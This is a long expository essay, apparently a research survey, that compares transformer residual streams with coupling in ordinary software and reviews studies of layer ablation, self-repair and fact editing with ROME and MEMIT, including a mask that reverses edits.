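Unpacking the characters saves time when there is little data, but in the first design it breaks every part that reads characters from their old locations. In the second, the programmer rewrites the inside of CHAR, which still returns the same character. Sorting on demand causes trouble in the first design because the output part is written to read a finished table. In the second, the output part only requests the next shift, so it doesn't matter when the sorting happens.

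The second design follows a principle Parnas called information hiding. Each part contains one decision that is likely to change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about that decision. Programmers usually also want low coupling, meaning that parts depend little on each other, and high cohesion, meaning that the contents of each part belong together.

Even the second design leaked some information. The shifter's definition fixed the order in which it listed the shifts, although the other parts didn't need a fixed order. This ruled out a version that produced the shifts in alphabetical order from the start, and Parnas called the restriction a design error.

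A transformer resembles the first design because its layers are steps in a computation. Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to divide a program by its processing steps, since the decisions people want to change tend to affect several steps. Recalling a fact may likewise involve several layers. If so, no single layer contains everything an editor has to change, however the layers communicate.

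### Weak links and strong ones

In Parnas's example, a change either affects a part or doesn't. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) considers how strongly parts are linked, using the example of a building divided into rooms, which are divided into cubicles. The outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles insulate badly.

Suppose a building has two rooms, each with two cubicles of equal size. The cubicles in one room start at 10 and 20 degrees, and those in the other at 30 and 40. After a few hours the first room is at about 15 degrees throughout and the second at about 35. After several days the whole building is at about 25.

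Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning the links between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently. In the long run, it depends on the others only in aggregate. The average temperature of the second room affects the first, but how heat was originally spread among the second room's cubicles hardly matters.

In a transformer, one could look for groups of blocks with strong virtual weights inside each group and weak ones between groups. Simon thought systems in which almost everything is linked equally strongly to everything else were rare, but he called the economy a partial exception because consumption is strongly linked to most industries. An economy is therefore nearly decomposable only if consumption gets special treatment. The residual stream might also need special treatment.

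Weak links would still not guarantee small side effects, because heat flow evens out differences and a transformer's nonlinear steps need not.

### Shared variables in Linux

The closest thing in ordinary software to the residual stream is a global variable, a named piece of data that any part of a program can use. When two parts use the same global variable, programmers call this common coupling, and they generally consider it one of the worst kinds of dependence between parts. In *Maintainability of the Linux Kernel* (2001), Stephen Schach and colleagues measured how common coupling grew in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

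They examined 365 successive versions of Linux. For each of 17 kernel files, they identified the global variables it used and counted how many other files also used them. The number of lines in the kernel files grew roughly linearly from version to version, while the number of shared-variable links grew exponentially. A statistical model with a separate exponential curve for each file explained 94.6% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of links.

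A file can gain links without being edited. If two files use the same variable, each has one link. If programmers then write ten more files that use it, each of the original two has 11 links. Over six successive versions in 1998, a 79-line kernel file called Panic.c went from 914 links to 946, although nobody had edited it.

Schach and colleagues predicted that unless somebody restructured Linux, it would eventually become extremely hard to change one part without breaking an apparently unrelated one. Programmers are still developing Linux a quarter of a century later, so either something slowed the growth in links between files or the count of links overstates the difficulty. Linux as a whole grew almost tenfold over the versions in the study, and more files will produce more links even if programmers use global variables no more freely. The count also doesn't distinguish files that only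 read a variable from files that change it.

Schach and colleagues acknowledged that no study had yet directly shown that coupling makes software harder to maintain. There is now some evidence that it does. In *A Methodology for Operationalizing Enterprise IT Architecture* (2019), Lagerström, MacCormack and colleagues found that tightly coupled business applications cost significantly more to change.

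The Linux count, like Q, would give every transformer the worst possible score. Whether that score is fair depends on what counts as one variable. Feitelson, Adeshiyan and colleagues raise the same question about Linux in *Fine-Grain Analysis of Common Coupling*. A single global variable in Linux can be a large structure with many fields, so two files that use different fields share the structure but may share no data. Similarly, two transformer blocks can use different subspaces of the stream, although subspaces, unlike fields, can overlap.

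### How far a change can reach in Mozilla

Counting direct links misses changes that spread through a chain of files. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin traced these chains of dependencies in the Mozilla web browser. They calculated its propagation cost, which is the average share of files that a change to one file could reach, either directly or through any number of other files.

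Suppose a program has four files, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on D. A change to D could reach all four files, a change to C three, a change to B two, and a change to A only A itself. That is 10 of the 16 possible pairs of changed file and affected file, or 62.5%. If a programmer removes B's dependence on C, the total falls to 6 of 16, or 37.5%.

Mozilla began as proprietary code, and its developers later redesigned it to make it more modular. The redesign cut the share of files that a change to one file could affect from about 17% to less than 3%, on average. The program was still a web browser, so most of the original coupling can't have been necessary for the task.

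The gain may not have lasted. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (Almossawi, 2013) measured 23 releases of Firefox, Mozilla's later browser. The propagation cost rose from 4% in version 1.0 to a peak of 24% in version 5.0, though these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tools were different. On average across the releases, a change to one file could affect about 10 files directly and about 2,300 indirectly. Between versions 3.5 and 5.0 the propagation cost rose even though the density of direct links fell, so removing links evidently does little good if the remaining ones still connect everything.

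The residual stream connects blocks directly, but it doesn't increase the number of blocks an edit could affect. In a transformer with 100 blocks, a change to any block can affect every later one, which gives a propagation cost of 50.5%. A plain chain of 100 blocks, in which each reads only the output of the one before it, has the same propagation cost because a change can pass from block to block.

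These measures all describe what a change could affect. Benkoczi, Gaur and colleagues (2018) look instead at which files programmers actually change together, and argue that dependencies in the code alone do not explain how software evolves. For a language model, the equivalent would be to make many edits and record which other answers change.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning systems are harder to divide than ordinary programs. They called one reason the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a developer adds, removes or changes an input and retrains the model, the weights on all the other inputs may change. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect.

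This rule of thumb comes from experience, and Sculley and colleagues did not test it in an experiment. It applies to very simple models too. Suppose a model predicts house prices by giving one weight to floor area and another to the number of rooms. If a developer removes floor area and retrains the model, the number of rooms will get more weight, because the two tend to rise together. This model has no layers or residual stream, so the change must come from training on related inputs.

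Editing a language model is different, because the other weights usually stay fixed. Two other problems that Sculley and colleagues describe are more similar to it. One is the "undeclared consumer", a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's maintainers. When they change the model, they may break that system, even if the change is an improvement. In a transformer, every later block is a potential undeclared consumer of what an earlier block writes.

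Correcting an error can also make a system worse if its other parts have adapted to that error. If a signal has always been slightly wrong, a model trained on it will have learned to compensate, so correcting the signal will make the model's predictions worse. Later transformer blocks may likewise have learned to compensate for an earlier block's errors. Correcting the earlier block could then make the answers worse, even if unrelated features don't overlap.

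Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's outputs, and keeping a frozen copy of a signal until developers have checked the new version. An ordinary transformer has neither safeguard. Each block can read any part of the residual stream, and it reads whatever the stream contains at that moment.

### A shared channel that stays modular

Many large software systems send all their messages through one channel, called a message bus. In a publish-subscribe system, some programs publish messages on the bus and others subscribe to the kinds they need. *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (Eugster, Felber and colleagues, 2003) gives a stock market example in which a broker's program subscribes to offers of shares in the company Telco at a price below 100. If sellers publish one offer at 120 and another at 90, the program receives only the offer at 90.

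The seller's program doesn't need information about the subscribers, and the broker's program doesn't need information about the publishers. Programmers can add, remove or replace either program without changing the other. The two programs don't have to run at the same time if the system stores messages. Eugster and colleagues therefore describe the programs as decoupled, although they share a bus.

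Programs can subscribe to messages by topic, content or type. In topic-based systems, every message goes to a named topic, such as stock quotes. Each topic works like a channel of its own, so the programs arguably no longer share one channel. Content-based systems don't need this division because they select messages by what is in them, as the broker's price limit does. Type-based systems select messages by their declared type, which also lets a compiler check, before the program runs, that a subscriber can handle what it will receive.

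The bus is modular only as long as publishers and subscribers use the same message format. If sellers began to give prices in pence instead of pounds, the broker's program would miss nearly every offer it was meant to catch, even though nobody had edited it.

The message bus is a strong counterexample to the simple form of the sharing hypothesis, because it shows that a shared channel does not have to make local changes difficult. It also fits the findings on crosstalk between genes, where interference came from sharing combined with imperfect recognition, whereas recognition on a message bus is close to perfect.

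### What the residual stream has instead

The residual stream has only rough equivalents of the features that keep a message bus modular:

| Feature | Message bus | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A topic name, type or filter, which a message either matches or doesn't | A subspace, which can partly overlap with others |
| Separate messages | Each message stays whole | All contributions are added into one vector |
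| Sender | A message's header can name it | Nothing marks which block wrote what |
| Format | Programmers declare it | Only the weights of the blocks that write and read it determine it |

The first difference probably matters most for side effects. The system always keeps two topics separate, even if their names differ by only one letter, whereas overlapping directions in the stream interfere with each other.

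Addition also makes a contribution to the stream harder to withdraw than a message on a bus. A publisher can withdraw a message that the bus still holds because the message remains a distinct object. To withdraw an earlier block's contribution from the stream, a later block has to write its exact negative, which requires computing what the earlier block wrote.

The lack of a declared format matters less while a model's weights are fixed, because the later blocks then read each signal the same way on every prompt. An editor who worked out which direction those blocks read as "France" could write in that direction, much as a programmer adds a new publisher to a message bus. How well the edit works should depend on how well the editor knows the format.

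Further training removes this stability. One block can change how it writes a signal while the blocks that read the signal change to match, leaving the model's ordinary answers the same. An edit that still used the old format would stop working. This could partly explain why Cheng and colleagues found that edits degraded when fine-tuning changed only the layers around them, although they did not test this. The format is most constrained at the two ends of the stream, where every token has its own input and output vectors.

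None of these features requires a separate channel for each group of blocks. Separate streams would give the model something like fixed topics, but training the model so that its directions overlap less would also improve the addresses, and all blocks could still share one stream.

### Programs are written to be read

The comparison with software has a serious weakness, because people write programs for other people to read and change, but nobody writes a model's weights. Parnas pointed out that the two designs for the index could assemble into identical runnable programs. The first would still be hard to change and the second easy, because programmers edit the source code, not the assembled program. A language model has only the equivalent of the assembled program, so someone editing it has no better-organized version to work from.

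Programmers also notice the problems that coupling causes and can decide how to respond, whereas nobody makes such judgements about a model's weights during training. In a 2007 exchange among Linux developers, Christoph Hellwig wrote that they usually try to avoid global variables, or else keep each one inside a single file and provide functions for using it, which is again information hiding. Theodore Tso replied that splitting code into tiny units for the sake of abstraction is a bad idea too.

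Parnas warned that the second design, which used information hiding, would usually run more slowly if every request between parts were an ordinary function call. He suggested tools that would insert the code directly where it was needed, which might leave the finished program with no clear boundaries between its parts. Training would likewise tend to remove boundaries inside a transformer if they used capacity that could otherwise reduce its prediction error.

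A model with no readable source could still have well-separated knowledge. Someone who had only the machine code for Parnas's second design could work out which instructions fetch characters and replace just those. Interpretability researchers try to do something similar with weights. Models may also tolerate small changes better than programs do, since a language model usually gives the same answer after a slight disturbance to its residual stream, while a single wrong character can stop a program from running.

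## Deleting a layer: why a component can go and its function stay

Deleting a whole layer is a much harsher test than a slight disturbance. It breaks a network whose layers form a plain chain, but a network with a residual stream often works almost as well without one of its layers. However, someone editing a model usually wants to remove a component's function, and that function can remain after the component is deleted.

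### Image networks with and without addition

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) compared two networks trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. One was a VGG network, a plain chain of 15 layers. The other had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, each of which added its output to its input, as in a transformer. They deleted one layer or block at a time and tested the network without retraining it.

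Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a somewhat larger effect. In a residual network, a deletion changes x + f(x) to x, so the next block still receives most of its usual input. In a plain chain such as VGG, a deletion changes f(x) to x, so the next layer receives input in a format that never occurred in training.

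Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. A plain chain has only one path, so deleting any block breaks it. Most paths in the 54-block network run through about 27 blocks, but almost all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These short paths are also the most likely to survive. After ten deletions, 34% of the paths through 5 blocks remain, 10% of those through 10 blocks, and only 0.04% of those through 27.

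The error rate rose with the number of deletions, from about 6% in the intact network to about 20% after ten, and performance fell sharply after 20 deletions.

Hewitt's objection to "linearity" applies to this explanation too, because the blocks are nonlinear, so the paths don't make independent contributions that can be added up. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because one layer is a larger share of a 15-layer network than one block is of a 54-block network. This difference seems unlikely to explain why deleting any one layer reduced the VGG network to chance performance.

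The same comparison is harder to make for transformers. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) suggests that trained transformers tolerate rearranged layers because residual connections lead the layers to share a representation. It leaves open whether transformers without these connections would break if their layers were rearranged.

### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied what happens inside a language model after such a loss in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then replaced one block's output at the last token with the output it had produced on other prompts.

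Because the stream is a sum, each block makes its own contribution to the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The direct effect of ablating a block is the change in that score if every other block's output stays the same. The total effect also includes the responses of later blocks. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removing an important block should disrupt the blocks that depend on it.

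In one example, the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, and the attention block in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Self-repair is the broader term for any response of later components that makes up for an ablation.

Late MLP blocks compensated differently. They normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lowered it less after the attention block that had been raising it was ablated. Suppose an attention block adds 10 to the score and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 7. Removing the attention block also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10, even though no other component has taken over the attention block's function.

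In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, both kinds together restored about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variation, and almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks. Ablating the earliest layers, by contrast, had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later blocks depended on their output.

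An earlier explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model predicted the next token better without the head.

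### Where the compensation comes from

Some of it needs no response from any attention or MLP block. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and the division then magnifies everything that is left. If the replacement output contributes nothing to the score, the change is

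change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score − (S/S′) × d

where S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation and d is the head's direct contribution. With an old score of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

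Later work confirms that rescaling is only part of the explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Removing them reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the normalization factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

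The shared stream probably helps make such backups possible. Rushing and Nanda took the stream the main heads read and fed it to the backup heads, which then began to copy the name too. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, the request stays in the stream for a later head to read. They also note that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups.

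Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on after a failure, because they already oppose the signal in the intact model. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much other components downstream contributed to the verdict:

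contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it indicates the opposite verdict. With own = 1 and γ = −3, a component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when λ is 0. Its response follows the same straight line throughout, although the change can look like a backup switching on.

Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The slopes tended to be steeper where a component's reading direction aligned more closely with the main neuron's writing direction. This suggests that much of the compensation passes through ordinary connections in the stream, and that someone editing the model could partly predict it from the weights. But the researchers studied one task and chose components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the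 proportions may not hold elsewhere.

They attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 30% figure, because replacing a signal with its opposite may not shorten the stream the way deleting it does.

Compensation also depends on what is removed, not just on how much. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backup heads no longer stood out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found that compensation in an image model depended on the content of the removed block, not the size of the disturbance.

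### How loosely the layers are coupled

McGrath and colleagues concluded that a language model's layers are mostly loosely coupled, meaning that ablating one affects only a few later ones. The compensating block was the only attention block whose direct contribution to the answer changed much. But this measure leaves out information that a block writes and only later blocks use. The compensating block might have supplied the features that the others needed.

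In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, while it processed school mathematics problems, and measured how each later layer's whole output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed later layers' outputs, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. The second-half layers still mattered about as much as the first-half layers for predicting the next token. Loose coupling therefore seems to describe the second half of this model much better than the first.

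Neighbouring layers can be closely coupled even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. That is much further from zero than the 1/64 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, the next layer partly replaced it, especially early in the model.

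This reversal is learned during training. In the open model OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it, although they also have residual streams. Where it occurs, the next layer may cancel part of what an editor adds to the stream, so the editor may have to add a stronger signal.

How replaceable a layer is also depends on where the model normalizes the stream. Most current models use Pre-LN, which rescales only the copy that each block reads. The stream itself keeps growing, so later blocks have to make larger updates to change the stream's direction by the same amount. According to *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), this growth pushes deep layers towards passing their input on almost unchanged. *Mix-LN* (2024) found that removing most layers after the first did negligible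 harm to a small Pre-LN model.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a Pre-LN model with one that also normalizes the sum after each addition, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The first layer was essential in both. Deleting one of the other early layers did more harm in the second model, so those layers were less redundant there. In both models, and in two others with 70 billion parameters or more, deleting a deeper layer did more harm, which conflicts with the idea that the deepest layers are the redundant ones. The findings of these studies differ on which layers are redundant, but they show that models with additive streams can differ considerably in how replaceable their layers are.

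*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) attributes redundancy across layers to the architecture rather than to a fault in training. But it measures redundancy in the accumulated stream, which is a running sum and so is usually similar from one layer to the next. That similarity alone doesn't show that a layer's contribution can be removed.

### Removing a component and removing what it did

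These results are evidence against the simplest form of the sharing hypothesis, in which changing one block disrupts every block that reads the stream. Adding each component's output to the stream makes a component easier to remove, because the rest of the sum remains in a format that later blocks can use.

The same redundancy makes an ability harder to remove. Deleting only the three main heads in GPT-2 small would leave its ability to complete the sentence almost intact, and most of the backup heads would hardly seem to matter if tested separately. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Unlearning methods that pick their targets by ablating one component at a time could therefore miss much of what they need to change.

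An ablation changes activations for one run, while an edit changes weights permanently. If an edit sets a block's output weights to zero, later blocks respond just as they do when an ablation replaces that block's output with zeros, because they receive the same stream. But an ablation removes everything the block does on a prompt, whereas a local edit has to change one fact and leave the block's other work intact. Overall accuracy after a deletion is weak evidence of whether such an edit is possible, because a model could lose a few rarely used facts without a visible change in its average score.

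An ablation also can't show what further training will do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one attention head while a model was fine-tuned on the name-completion task. Self-repair for that head increased steadily and then changed abruptly, so the compensation an editor measures before fine-tuning may be quite different afterwards.

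## Changing one fact: what ROME overwrites and what it leaves

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) adjusts a single weight matrix to give one subject a new property, rather than removing a whole component. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented it mainly as a way to test where a model stores facts. ROME changes the model's answer very reliably, but recent experiments suggest that the old fact usually remains in the model after the edit.

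### Tracing a fact to a layer

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, recalls the object, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
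2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back a saved activation at one token and layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that activation matters.

On 1,000 facts the model could recall, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6.

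The researchers got those last two figures by restoring the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single block's output generally had a negligible effect. So the original evidence already pointed to a stretch of layers rather than a single layer.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers detect the subject and add its properties to the stream, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well.

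### The rank-one update

ROME treats an MLP block's writing matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. A key k is the pattern of neuron activity that goes with a subject, and its value v is the vector that the block adds to the stream, so that Wk = v.

To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes a key and a new value. The key, k\*, is the neuron activity at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. The value, v\*, is a block output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were before the edit, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

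The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys that the block already stores, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best fit between them, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. A best fit satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The new matrix should minimize the same error while meeting the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard method for such a condition, Lagrange multipliers, adds a term with an unknown vector Λ:

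Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for K Kᵀ gives

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition Ŵk\* = v\* gives the unknown vector:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The numerator is the difference between what the block should write and what it wrote before. The whole change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Nobody can list all the keys a block stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from neuron activity on Wikipedia text.

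The formula also predicts the side effects inside the edited block. For another subject with key k, the block's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The fraction measures how much the two patterns of neuron activity overlap, and C⁻¹ gives less weight to overlap in neurons that are often active. Suppose a block has two neurons, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k\* is (1, 1). A subject that activates only the first neuron, which is the more active one, receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change, while a subject that activates only the second receives 80%. Without C, both would receive 50%. ROME therefore changes the block's output less for common patterns, and more for rare ones, than it would without C.

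Dividing by k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\* can badly damage the model. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a single edit to GPT-2 XL that relocated China to Antarctica. The denominator and the size of the weight change were both about a thousand times outside their normal range, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Earlier work had found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. A corrected version, r-ROME, avoids the collapse without changing the stream, so the problem was in ROME's formula.

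### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from their CounterFact dataset, one edit at a time. They used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Share of test cases | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the old one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
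| The same, with the question reworded | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Right answer still ahead for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J changed the answer just as reliably, but the share in the last row fell to 10.3%. These results made ROME look precise in 2022. For example, after ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several wordings but still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics.

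All three rows compare answer probabilities, so an edit counts as a success when the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the old fact is still in the weights.

### Spreading the change over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends the same approach to thousands of facts at once. Because the residual stream is a sum, MEMIT can split a change across several MLP blocks. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8.

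For each fact, MEMIT first finds the change in the stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer would contribute exactly a sixth if its edit did not alter the outputs of the blocks between it and layer 8. Those outputs do change, so MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer and measures what is still missing.

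Within a layer, the change to the writing matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the vectors the block still has to add for them. C₀ corresponds to C, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect what the block already stores. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT both aim to preserve old associations while adding new ones. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error, so it can solve for many facts in one step.

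After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J ranked the new answer above the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the question was reworded. It still ranked the right answer higher for 73.7% of similar subjects, down from 83.5% before the edits.

### Does a fact have an address?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer.

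The tracing result and editing success were almost unrelated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they scored reworded questions and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They also tried to make the old answer less likely without inserting a new one, where the old fact's location should matter most. Across all their tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

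The high success rate of edits at almost every layer may matter more than the missing correlation. Causal tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and MEMIT can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They tested only short factual prompts on two models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

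Causal tracing is still useful for choosing which token to edit, since it identified the last token of the subject and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The layer it identifies seems less stable. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got layers 16, 12 and 20, though they tried only a handful of facts.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edits to a model's internal activations at randomly chosen places, and found that these could be as effective as training the whole model towards the same behaviour.

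A fact in these models therefore doesn't seem to have a single location that an editor can target. Editing almost any middle layer can change the answer, but the edit can succeed without touching most of the weights that hold the old fact, which makes the fact hard to remove.

### One mask that undoes most edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested directly whether the old fact survives. They made thousands of separate ROME edits and then looked for one set of weights whose removal would undo every edit. They represented this set with a mask, a grid with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. A zero switches the weight off, and a one leaves it at its edited value.

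They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, each in its own copy of the matrix. The training favoured masks that put the old answer clearly ahead of the new one, kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model, and switched off few weights. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on 1,000 other edits.

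| Method and model | Weights switched off in the masked layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Unseen edits where the original top prediction returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
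| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

"Reversed" means only that the old answer became more probable than the new one, which could happen if the mask made the new answer much less probable and left both very unlikely. The last column is stricter because it counts cases where the model's top answer returned to what it was before the edit. The results are clearly weaker on Qwen2.5, the largest of the three models, where the ROME mask also switched off more weights.

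The researchers used the old answers to train the mask, so the mask itself could in principle have supplied them. That can't explain how it reversed edits it hadn't been trained on, unless it merely favoured answers that are common for a given relation. Holmov and colleagues therefore also tried 1,000 edits involving ten relations that were absent from training. The ROME mask still reversed 77% of them on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2. The drop on Llama suggests that part of its mask was specific to the relations it had been trained on, but most of the old facts must still have been in the model.

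The mask is more selective than simpler methods. One such method, which switches off the weights that an edit changed most, reversed over 90% of edits only after removing 30% of the matrix, and it requires a copy of the original weights. Only 18% of the weights that the mask removed had been changed substantially by the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the mask concentrated on a few of the stream's 1,600 coordinates. It switched off 74.6% of the weights that write to one of them, but less than 10% of the weights that write to most coordinates.

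Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for editing. The weights seem very helpful but not necessary, since more than a third of the edits succeeded without them.

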